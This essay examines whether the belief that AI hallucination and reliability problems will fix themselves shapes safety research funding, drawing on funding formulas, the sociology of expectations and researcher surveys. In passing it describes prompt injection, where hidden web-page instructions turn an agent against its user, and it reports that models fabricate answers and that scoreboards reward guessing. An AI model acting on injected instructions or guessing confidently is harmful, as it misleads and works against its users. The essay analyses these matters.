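# Do beliefs that AI reliability problems will be solved anyway affect which safety research gets funded?

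## The belief, the research it concerns and the questions to be answered

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes state falsehoods as fact. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists documented cases, including an invented discount fare for bereaved airline passengers and a legal brief that cited a nonexistent precedent. An engineer whose support chatbot makes mistakes like the invented fare can pay for a checking system, perhaps software that compares each answer with the airline's published policies and sends doubtful ones to a person. The engineer can instead leave the product unchanged and wait for the next model, which may make the mistake less often.

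Some prominent people in the industry recommend waiting for better models. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, estimated in a February 2026 podcast interview that extra software around a model might raise its performance by 10 to 20 percent, a gain that the next model wipes out. The interview is transcribed in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that 95 percent of startups should plan on rapid improvement in the models, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance-software company Ramp, says in Anthropic's interview series *Office Hours* that Ramp's engineers kept building supports around weak models and removing them as the models improved. When something does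 not work yet, Sengottuvelu advises trusting that the model will get there: "With that belief alone, just ship it and wait." Ramp still limits what its agents can reach, keeps several layers of safeguards and runs its own code-review bot.

The solved-by-default belief is the expectation that scale, ordinary product development or future AI will fix a problem without dedicated research funding. People who fund AI safety research, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing harm, must decide whether to pay for work on a problem that may go away. Engineers face the same choice, but funders wait longer for results. If invented facts and erratic behaviour will disappear over the next few generations of models anyway, a grant to study how to catch them achieves little. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, dropped a plan to pay a team to develop certain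 AI capabilities because it had come to expect many of them to "come online soon by default", as programme director David Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

### The research and who pays for it

Scaling means increasing computing power, data and model size without changing the methods. Training the same kind of network with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) is scaling, but connecting the model to a search engine is not, even if the developer gives both products a higher version number.

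A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its makers intend, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Suppose an AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf as well as answering questions, completes 80 of every 100 bookings. If the failures are always bookings in the same two currencies, staff can take those over, but if a different 20 fail each day, staff have to check all 100 and the agent is much less useful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from aviation and nuclear engineering, turns it into formal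 metrics, and argues that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that lacks robustness because it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes a driverless car that has learned to stop for red octagons and then meets a stop sign that looks different. Some changes are deliberate, such as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page acts against its user.

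Verification research studies how to check, by proof or systematic testing, that a system or its output meets a stated requirement. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every case. Dalrymple wants AI systems to write code that comes with its own proof, which a small trusted program can then check. The reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, is that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and the means of checking it have not kept pace. A proof shows only that the stated requirement is met, so proving that the chatbot never quotes a fare from outside the database does not prevent wrong fares if the database is wrong.

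Oversight research studies how people, with or without AI help, can supervise systems whose output is hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts agree on what counts as success in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. They may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, and human judges make systematic errors on some fuzzy tasks. One technique under study is debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue and criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Researchers hope the exchange brings up considerations the judge would have missed.

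Companies, philanthropies, governments and investors pay for these kinds of research. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The count excludes unpublished work. Governments pay through agencies such as ARIA and, in the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The US agency funds a project to remove a whole class of memory errors from old software by translating it into a safer programming language. Philanthropic donors support work that no customer will buy, and investors back firms that hope to sell testing or monitoring tools. Bengio and colleagues describe governments, industry and donors as supporters of protective research that markets may not provide enough of.

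### Three versions of the belief

Someone who expects a reliability problem to go away may be relying on scale, on customers or on future AI.

The scale version has a good argument behind it for some errors and a poor one for others. In pretraining, the first stage of development, a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. A stranger's birthday follows none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, put a number on the difference. They show that any model which generates statements can also serve as a classifier that sorts valid statements from errors: if the model gives a statement more than a certain probability, count it as valid. A model that sorts badly must then also generate badly, and the relation is

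err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and err_iiv is the share that the classifier missorts. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. So where the data have no pattern, the classifier missorts statements and the model generates false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. More text might shrink that share, but a bigger model trained on the same text would not. The bound applies before the later stages of training, and a model can avoid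 it by saying "I don't know".

Measurements of coding models show a similar split. *Refusing the Impossible* counts a model as hallucinating whenever it goes along with a request it should refuse.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports tests that asked models for code that theory rules out. Models with at most 7 billion parameters hallucinated 84 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those with 80 billion or more. However, on the two hardest groups of prompts about software packages that do not exist but plausibly could, the largest models still fabricated an answer 85 percent of the time.

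The market version relies on customers to demand a fix and companies to supply it. There is certainly demand. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study by Anthropic of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. There are results too. OpenAI compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
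| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model guessed less than the older one, though it had no more knowledge. This looks like a result of training choices, and it doesn't support the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucination. OpenAI rejects that idea. It gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can respond that it doesn't know the language, while a model with a little knowledge of Māori has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

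But customers do not all want the same thing. The president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, told Fortune (2023) that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave clients angles they would never have thought of. Public scoreboards also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that guesses a birthday has one chance in 365 of scoring, and a model that abstains has none. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also raises the concern that companies may avoid studying or publicising harms that would hurt sales of products already on the market.

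Delaney and colleagues asked which safety research companies have reason to do, considering reputation, regulation and whether the work makes products more useful. They found that companies have good reason to train models on human ratings. Only 2 of the 80 papers they reviewed were about safety by design, a category that includes formal proofs about a system's behaviour, and they did not expect companies' incentives to do this work to grow much. Their data end in mid-2024, and companies' priorities may have shifted since. Still, market incentives could fix chatbots that invent fares without leading companies to develop verification by proof.

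In the future-AI version of the belief, AI systems that do research will fix the reliability problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, looked at the score and began again, for up to 48 hours. The ten target failures included claims that a supplied source does not support and confident answers where a model should express doubt. For all ten, a model trained with the top method did better than the untreated model on a test the agents had not seen. The agents' best methods also did better than proposals from experienced human researchers, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs.

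Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the rest of the field, where tasks are fuzzy and nobody has a trustworthy score. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. In physics, later experiments usually expose an error, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw. The two papers are compatible. Automated research looks promising for the kinds of hallucination that tests capture, and much less certain for the problems oversight research is meant to solve.

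Evidence for one version of the belief often has no bearing on another. Chen and colleagues improved models without making them larger, so their success doesn't support the argument for scale, and researchers rather than customers chose the failures. A gap between small and large models isn't evidence of what companies will choose to build. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely, though no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical uses require. A falling error rate from one release to the next is the evidence people see most often, but it can't be used to distinguish between the versions. Newer models may be larger, but developers have also changed how they train them and given many of them tools for looking things up.

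Some of those changes began as safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, started as a safety technique, and companies adopted it because it also made chatbots more helpful. Customers may have thought the improvement simply arrived with the next model, even though dedicated research had come first.

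### A folk belief and three questions about it

A folk belief is a working assumption that people pass on informally and seldom test. Advice to wait for the next model is a folk belief when people repeat it on podcasts and in conversations with founders without giving a date or an error rate that anyone could later check. A folk belief may still be true. Cherny recalls that Claude Code wrote perhaps a tenth of Cherny's own code at its public release, and the bet that models would become good at coding proved correct.

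Folk beliefs can also be pessimistic. According to a 2024 notice for ARIA's programme on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees because people considered them "impossible or impractical". Low spending on a kind of research is therefore weak evidence that funders expect the problem to be solved anyway, since they also avoid problems they think are hopeless.

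Three questions need separate answers: how widely the belief is held, whether it affects which research gets funded, and whether it is correct. A widespread belief may not affect any grants, and one that redirects a lot of money may still be correct.

One question is who holds the belief. Surveys can show how common it is if researchers ask the right people a specific question. Essays, forums and interviews show which arguments people make, but not how many people accept them. Surveys can also measure perceived consensus, which is what members of a field think most of their colleagues believe.

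One question is whether the belief affects which research gets funded. Grant records show what funders paid for, but only funding decisions with stated reasons can connect that spending to the belief. The most reliable record of spending is an itemized grant, meaning a single award with a named amount, because annual totals combine many purposes and a pledge may never be paid.

One question is whether the belief has proved right. Measuring models of different sizes and release dates can show which errors have declined, and comparing old forecasts with outcomes can show whether the people who expected the decline were well calibrated or just lucky.

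## How a belief about solvability could change a funding decision

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, picks causes and individual grants by three criteria: importance (how large and severe a problem is), tractability (how likely extra money is to bring progress), and neglectedness (whether the problem lacks attention and resources). It has chosen causes this way since its earliest days, according to its article in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

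The criteria become arithmetic in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people deciding which problem to work on:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a problem, and a 10 percent increase would solve 1 percent of it. Another $1 million would provide that increase. If spending were already $100 million, the same $1 million would be a 1 percent increase and would solve about a tenth of a percent of the problem.

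What other people will do later is harder to account for. 80,000 Hours advises asking whether markets, governments or other donors will solve the problem anyway. Its guide also separates direct effort from indirect effort, which comes from people pursuing some other goal. Few institutes work on preventing the causes of ageing, for example, and most of the progress probably comes from general biomedical research. Similarly, a company that trains a better model to win customers puts indirect effort into reducing hallucinations. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness, and then gives a lower tractability score to problems that get a lot of indirect effort. It says it has no general method for effort that hasn't happened yet. Funders have to make their own forecast, and the belief that a problem will be solved anyway can affect their decision through that forecast.

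The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Low current spending can mislead a funder if companies are about to spend a lot.

### A worked example

A simple model gives the forecast a term of its own. For grants of equal size,

value of a grant = importance × chance the grant succeeds × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that somebody else solves the problem in time anyway. With illustrative numbers, let importance be 100 units and the chance of success 10 percent. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the value of the grant from 8 units to 2, a quarter of what it was. If the funder pays for anything worth at least 5 units, the belief has decided the matter. A grant worth 40 units at the lower p would still be worth 10 at the higher one, and the funder would pay for it either way.

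Disagreements among optimists affect the value of funding the research proportionally more than disagreements among pessimists. Raising the estimated probability that the problem will be solved anyway from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces that value by a ninth, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 halves it.

A cut to a quarter is small compared with the differences between causes. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, so the cut lowers the score by about 1.2 points. On the same scale, factory farming scores more than six points higher than global health on neglectedness. A funder whose p rises from 0.2 to 0.8 might therefore choose a different project within AI safety, but would rarely leave the field. If p rises to 0.99 instead, the score falls by 3.8 points, and leaving becomes more plausible.

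A reviewer can also count the belief twice, by marking a grant down because the field is crowded with companies and then marking it down again because the reviewer expects those companies to succeed.

### What the formula leaves out

In February 1991 an American Patriot battery failed to track an Iraqi missile, which hit a warehouse in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause appears to have been a tiny error in how the software represented time. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that engineers had already found the error, but that the corrected software arrived a day too late.

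The formula leaves out the benefit of ending harm sooner. Suppose the 100 units of importance represent ten years of harm at 10 units a year. A fix is certain to arrive after six years without the grant, but would arrive after three if the grant succeeded. Because the fix is certain, p is 1 and the grant's value under the formula is zero. But the grant has a one in ten chance of preventing 30 units of harm, so it is worth 3 units.

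A funder may also overestimate p by treating possible fixes as independent. If scale, customers and future AI each have an independent 0.5 chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one works is 0.875. But all three may depend on somebody noticing the errors, and perhaps nobody will notice them on the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. If the three always succeed or fail together, p is only 0.5 and the grant is worth four times as much.

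Correlation can also lower the value of a grant. The grant matters only if the other fixes fail, and they may fail because the problem is hard. Suppose a project has a 12 percent chance of success if the default fixes work and a 2 percent chance if they don't. At p = 0.8, its overall chance is 10 percent, but it is worth only 0.4 units, compared with 2 if its chance were 10 percent in both cases. This is a reason not to pay academics for a slight variation on what companies already do, and to prefer methods that would fail for different reasons, as verification by proof probably would.

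Waiting can also delay research that takes years to mature. If a verification project needs five years, a funder who waits three years to see what the next models can do will get the results in year eight. Waiting does less harm when a team can start at short notice, but a field without funding may have no team. 80,000 Hours gives another reason to fund some early work: a problem nobody has tried to solve could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think.

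### When optimism raises the value of checking

AI output and tools for checking it may be what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with cars and roads. Suppose a company's programmers write 1,000 programs a year, and 10 percent of them, or 100, have a serious fault. AI agents then start writing 100,000 programs a year, of which 1 percent, or 1,000, are faulty. The error rate is a tenth of what it was, but there are ten times as many faulty programs. If the company's reviewers can read 2,000 programs a year, they could review all of the programmers' work but can review only 2 percent of the agents' programs.

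In the formula, importance and p have risen together. If importance stays the same, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the value of a grant to a quarter. A fourfold rise in importance cancels that cut, and a larger rise makes the grant worth more than before. AI that helps write proofs would also raise the chance of success. Someone who expects a great deal from AI could therefore sensibly spend more on verification. ARIA, which dropped capabilities work that it expected to arrive by default, may be an example.

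The argument is weaker if good checking tools will also arrive by default. A funder then needs to estimate the probability of that separately, and an old case suggests that it may not be high. MacKenzie describes VIPER, a microchip that Britain's Ministry of Defence developed in the 1980s with a formal proof that its design matched its specification. The press greeted it as a triumph, but by late 1990 sales were far below expectations. Computer scientists had sharply criticised the claim of proof, and a small firm that had licensed the technology sued for damages but went out of business before the case was heard. VIPER is weak evidence about demand, because it was a single disputed product sold partly during a recession. Still, people can need verification without buying it, and the tools may then depend on grants.

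### Acting on other people's optimism

A programme officer, the person at a funder who selects grants, can act on the solved-by-default belief without holding it. Suppose an officer puts p at 0.3, which makes the grant in the example worth 7 units, but thinks most researchers would say 0.8. If the officer gives the two figures equal weight, p becomes 0.55 and the grant is worth 4.5 units, which is below the 5-unit bar. Deferring to experts is often sensible, but these experts might have said 0.3 if asked. Other officers may keep their own estimate but worry about defending the grant to a board they assume is optimistic. Researchers who expect a refusal may never apply. Perceived consensus could affect funding in all these ways even if few people held the belief, and surveys have measured gaps between what researchers believe and what others think they believe.

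Sociologists call the study of how such expectations work the "sociology of expectations." *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) proposed studying how people use claims about the future to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, whether or not the claims come true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, used the same name. *The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) summarises a related argument from Jens Beckert's book *Imagined Futures*, that expectations give people a common focus and motivate decisions that affect who gets resources.

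Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe one way beliefs about a technology can affect funding. Somebody makes a vague promise about the technology, other people turn it into specific requirements, and those requirements justify a funded project. The cycle repeats, and the gap between promise and results may or may not narrow. Expectations can also collapse suddenly, and people then stop coordinating around them.

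Most promises of this kind draw money towards the thing promised, but the belief that reliability problems will be solved anyway would have to keep money away from something else. If the promise is that the next model will be reliable, the company training it is the one expected to meet the requirements, and outside researchers have no project to propose. This argument goes a step beyond the theory.

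Brown and Michael offer a partial parallel from xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator told the researchers that the regulatory committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because the members' task was "about whole organs". The expectation had influenced who sat on the committee, which had no specialist in other uses, such as treating the brain with animal cells. This evidence comes from a small set of interviews and concerns committee membership rather than grants. Brown and Michael also note that people tend to revise their memories of old expectations to fit what later happened.

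### Forecasts that change the outcome

Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a microchip will keep doubling at regular intervals, was partly self-fulfilling. MacKenzie argues that it guided the engineering and investment decisions of the people who then made it come true. People in the 1960s also expected airliners to keep getting faster, but that belief was not enough to make it happen.

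The belief that larger models will solve reliability problems anyway could fulfil itself in a similar way. Investors who expect larger models to stop hallucinating pay for larger models. Engineers who might have built checking tools take jobs training the models instead. The models improve, partly because so many people are working on them, and the forecast looks well founded. But nobody learns what the checking tools would have achieved with the same money. MacKenzie argues more generally that adoption brings experience and research, which improve a technology and lead to more adoption, so a technology may be the best because it was widely adopted.

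Expecting a problem to be solved anyway can also make a solution less likely. MacKenzie observes that belief in the safety of a technology may make it dangerous, and that overconfidence in computer systems seems to have been a major factor in accidents involving them. Some fixes in commercial products, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, began as safety research, so funders who neglect such research because they expect a problem to be solved anyway may reduce the chance that it will be.

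Suppose companies have a 0.8 chance of solving a problem if outside researchers supply them with tests and methods, and a 0.4 chance without that help. Each funder assumes the chance is 0.8, values its grant to the outside researchers at 2 units and stops funding them. Once every funder has stopped, the chance falls to 0.4 and the same grant would be worth 6 units. The forecast was accurate until the funders acted on it. A small donor can reasonably treat the chance as fixed, but a funder that provides most of a field's money can't, because its own decision changes the chance.

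### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it. As Brown and Michael explain the idea, uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they know how much can go wrong in the laboratory. It is lower among its users, and high again among outsiders and competitors. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the users are in the trough.

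MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found an example among nuclear weapons designers of confidence growing as experience was lost. When the United States stopped testing weapons for three years from 1958, designers came to rely more on computer programs. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". An underground test after the moratorium showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons.

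In AI, the people who train models are producers, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model is a user. A funder that has no technical staff and follows AI through product announcements is arguably a user too. If the trough applies, these users should be more confident than producers that reliability problems will go away.

The trough originally described confidence in existing technology, and Brown and Michael had to adapt it to cover expectations about the future. Scientists who are cautious in the laboratory make confident claims when they need investment, so one person can occupy two positions on the curve. The trough also narrows as disappointments accumulate, though people may not apply the lesson to the next technology. A kidney surgeon who had seen pig organs fail to become available expected stem cells to "move quite quickly", while a biotechnology researcher expected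 them to face the same obstacles.

Lahsen's study of climate modellers, based on observation and interviews, raises a bigger difficulty. Lahsen found it hard to separate the producers of models from the users, and the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. The same could be true of AI developers, since a firm that puts a million customer calls through a model may meet failures that the developer never tested for. A person's role may help to explain their confidence, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

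### What each account predicts

| Account | Surveys | Grant totals | Single decisions | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders discount grants by p | Funders with a high p give reliability research low priority | The share going to reliability research falls as optimism spreads | Refusals mention a fix that is coming anyway | Funders with high and low p back the same projects |
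| Checking tools are complements | People who expect the most from AI want more verification | Verification spending rises with forecasts of AI output | Awards mention the volume of AI work to check | Optimists cut verification, or adequate tools arrive without grants |
| Perceived consensus steers money | People overestimate how many colleagues hold the belief | Spending follows assumed opinion more closely than actual opinion | Officers defer to "the field" against their own estimate | Funders learn the true figures and decide as before |
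| The forecast defeats itself | Optimism fades after years of neglect | Cuts come first and slower progress follows | Funders return and mention the lack of outside research | Errors fall just as fast where outside funding stopped |
| The forecast fulfils itself | Optimism grows as money moves to scale | Investment in scale rises before errors fall | Investors mention expected reliability as a reason to pay for larger models | Errors persist despite the investment, or fall just as fast without it |
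| Users sit in a certainty trough | Users are more confident than model builders or outsiders | No clear prediction | Officers with research experience doubt default fixes more | Confidence rises steadily with closeness to the work |

Grant totals are the weakest of these tests. A flat total could mean that the belief has no effect, or that some funders left the field because of it while others began funding checking tools. Funders' stated reasons help, but a funder may say "this will be solved anyway" because it is more polite than "we doubt your team can do it". The most informative case would be a funder that changed its estimate of p, kept its budget and other criteria the same, and then reversed its decision about the same project.

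## What surveys of researchers and developers show

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared that November, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Their paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), reports responses to 32 contested statements, including a strong form of the belief that scale will solve reliability problems by default. The statement was that researchers could solve "any important real-world problem" in NLP, for practical purposes, just by running larger versions of the methods they already had on the computing power and data that might become available "this century". Only 17 percent of respondents agreed, though on average they guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would.

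Respondents answered two questions about each statement. First they gave their own view by choosing agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They had no neutral option, but they could say that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little or that they preferred not to answer, and the percentages exclude those answers. Then they predicted what share of the target group would agree or weakly agree, picking one of five ranges (0–20 percent, 20–40 percent and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges to measure perceived consensus. The idea of asking both questions came from the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers, who suspected that the "received wisdom" in a field may reflect what people think their colleagues think.

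The gap of 30 points on scaling was the widest in the survey, but respondents misjudged their colleagues on other statements too:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Predicted to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will solve any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical challenges | 25% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
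| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |

Some of the gap may come from uncertainty. People who don't know what their colleagues think will probably pick the middle range, which moves the average towards 50 percent whatever the truth is. Every prediction in the table is closer to 50 percent than the real figure is. But middling guesses can't explain the errors on two views that compete with scaling. About half of respondents thought that some important problems would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half thought that some would need assumptions that experts build into a model. Guesses of 50 percent would have been about right, yet the average predictions were at least 12 points too low. Respondents did overestimate how much their colleagues favored scale.

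A programme officer who defers to the field's opinion can't avoid misjudging it by asking whoever sounds most confident. The 5 percent of respondents who were completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group, although they numbered only about 16.

Michael and colleagues aimed their survey at active researchers, defined as people with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences. They advertised it on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference in Dublin, and sent personal emails to 568 prolific authors. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this definition, and the published results cover only them. They were about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified, and 73 percent of them were academics. People in the United States made up 58 percent of the group and people in China 3 percent, compared with 35 percent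 and 9 percent of the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

If the sample were random, the 17 percent would be within about four points of the true figure. But it wasn't random, and researchers who were fed up with scaling may have been more likely to respond. For the true figure to be 30 percent, people who disagreed with the statement would have to have been about twice as likely to respond as people who agreed. For it to be 47 percent, they would have to have been more than four times as likely. So most of the field probably did reject the statement in 2022, but the exact share is uncertain.

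A researcher doesn't have to be very sceptical to reject the statement, however, because it covers "any" important problem. Someone who expects scale to end hallucinations but doubts that it will ever produce good translation for a language with few written texts should disagree. A researcher could also agree and still want grants now, because "this century" allows 78 years for the computing power to arrive. The statement in the second row of the table is arguably closer to the belief that ordinary product development will be enough, since companies improve data and accuracy anyway. A quarter of respondents agreed with it, but it concerned ethical challenges in general and what could work "in principle".

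### Doubts about factuality in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, asked more directly about false statements. It surveyed the AI research community for a report that 24 researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent gave a corporate research environment. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

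Around 60 percent of respondents to the AAAI survey disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. AAAI defines a factual system as one that doesn't output false statements, so hallucinations are failures of factuality. Trustworthiness also covers whether people can understand the system, whether it is robust and whether it respects human values. When the AAAI panel wrote its chapter on the subject, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

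This question comes closer to reliability than any other in either survey, but it still doesn't measure the belief that reliability problems will be solved by default. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "soon" meant. Two researchers who both expect a fix in five years could answer differently because only one of them considers that soon, although both might advise a funder against a five-year project on the same problem. The question also didn't distinguish a fix that arrives by default from one that dedicated research produces. AAAI describes factuality and trustworthiness as the largest topic in AI research today, and someone could expect success because so many people are working on it. Therefore, not all of the roughly 40 percent who didn't disagree believe in a default solution, and some of the 60 percent who disagreed may believe in one.

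The word "solved" is also a problem, because most respondents (59 percent) thought that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined. Some suggested working on risk and mitigation instead of trying to "solve" it.

AAAI also asked respondents how important various remedies were. For factuality, 73 percent rated new neural network architectures as important or very important, and 70 percent said the same of external fact-checking tools. For trustworthiness, new architectures again ranked first (77 percent), followed by models that describe their reasoning (70 percent) and replacing neural networks with models people can understand (61 percent). Only 24 percent thought human-like personalities were important.

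The high ratings for new architectures suggest that many respondents didn't expect existing network designs to become factual through scale alone. The support for checking tools is more directly relevant to verification research. But respondents rated each remedy separately and could mark them all as important, and all six remedies for factuality found support. The ratings would therefore be of little help to a funder with money for only two of the six.

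The percentages are also based on fewer than the survey's 475 respondents, because people chose which chapters to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose embodied AI, which includes robots. AAAI doesn't report what share chose factuality. If half did, the 60 percent who doubted a quick solution would be about 140 people. More than three quarters of those who answered the factuality questions considered factuality relevant to their own research. These researchers may know best how hard the problem is, but they also have a reason to say it needs more work.

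For the reasoning chapter, AAAI asked which properties a process needs before it counts as reasoning, and only 37.4 percent of respondents selected "guaranteed correctness of inference results/outcomes". This figure doesn't measure support for verification, because a respondent could accept that reasoning sometimes produces wrong answers and still want every medical AI system to come with proofs. When asked about importance in the same chapter, 71.7 percent rated explainability and verifiability 6 or 7 out of 7.

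The survey's most quoted result concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. Views on AGI don't show what researchers expect about reliability. A researcher may think larger models will never be able to run a laboratory but will soon stop inventing legal precedents. Another may expect AGI within a few years and also expect it to fail in ways nobody can predict. The 60 percent figure, though smaller, is more relevant to reliability.

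### Which research respondents wanted

The AAAI chapters on evaluation and safety report that three quarters of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, while 8 percent disagreed. Evaluation means assessing how well and how safely an AI system performs, and it overlaps with verification research. Forty percent said the biggest obstacle was a lack of suitable methods, 26 percent chose the difficulty of seeing inside the systems, and 18 percent chose cost and time. If a lack of methods is the main obstacle, funding the development of better tests would do more good than funding more runs of existing ones.

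Ninety percent of respondents also devoted more than a tenth of their AI work to evaluation, and 30 percent devoted more than three tenths. Time is a better sign of priorities than a rating, because time spent on evaluation can't be spent on other work. But researchers have to evaluate new methods before publishing them, so these figures don't measure how many study evaluation as a subject in itself.

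While 75 percent of respondents saw a lack of rigour in evaluation, only 58 percent thought organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI without more compelling methods, and 17 percent disagreed. AAAI interprets this gap as a sign of concern that organisations are rushing AI into use without suitable checks. Such haste would weaken the case for leaving verification to customers, though a company might deploy a system now and start paying for checks after its first expensive failure.

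In the chapter on ethics and safety, 72 percent of respondents favoured technical research to tackle AI safety, 74 percent favoured education and 61 percent favoured regulation. Fifty-eight percent were worried about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, highlights a result from the AGI chapter, where respondents did have to choose between priorities. Seventy-seven percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23 percent preferred the direct pursuit. These answers show broad support for safety work among researchers, but they don't rank verification, oversight and robustness against one another, and a funder that has already decided to support AI safety needs that ranking.

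A video panel from July 2026 offers a small sign that the chapter on factuality isn't completely out of date. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) introduces the discussion, whose three participants included Henry Kautz, the chapter's chair. Smith's outline still describes preventing false outputs as "AI's toughest problem". The framing of one small panel can't show what the 475 respondents would answer now.

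### Company staff compared with outsiders

If people who work at AI companies expect faster progress than everyone else, funders who take advice from them may estimate a higher p, the chance that somebody else solves a problem in time anyway. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

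A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults surveyed in August 2026 had similar views of what AI can do now. Their theories of the economy were similar too, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. So the main disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, which a funder also has to estimate when setting p.

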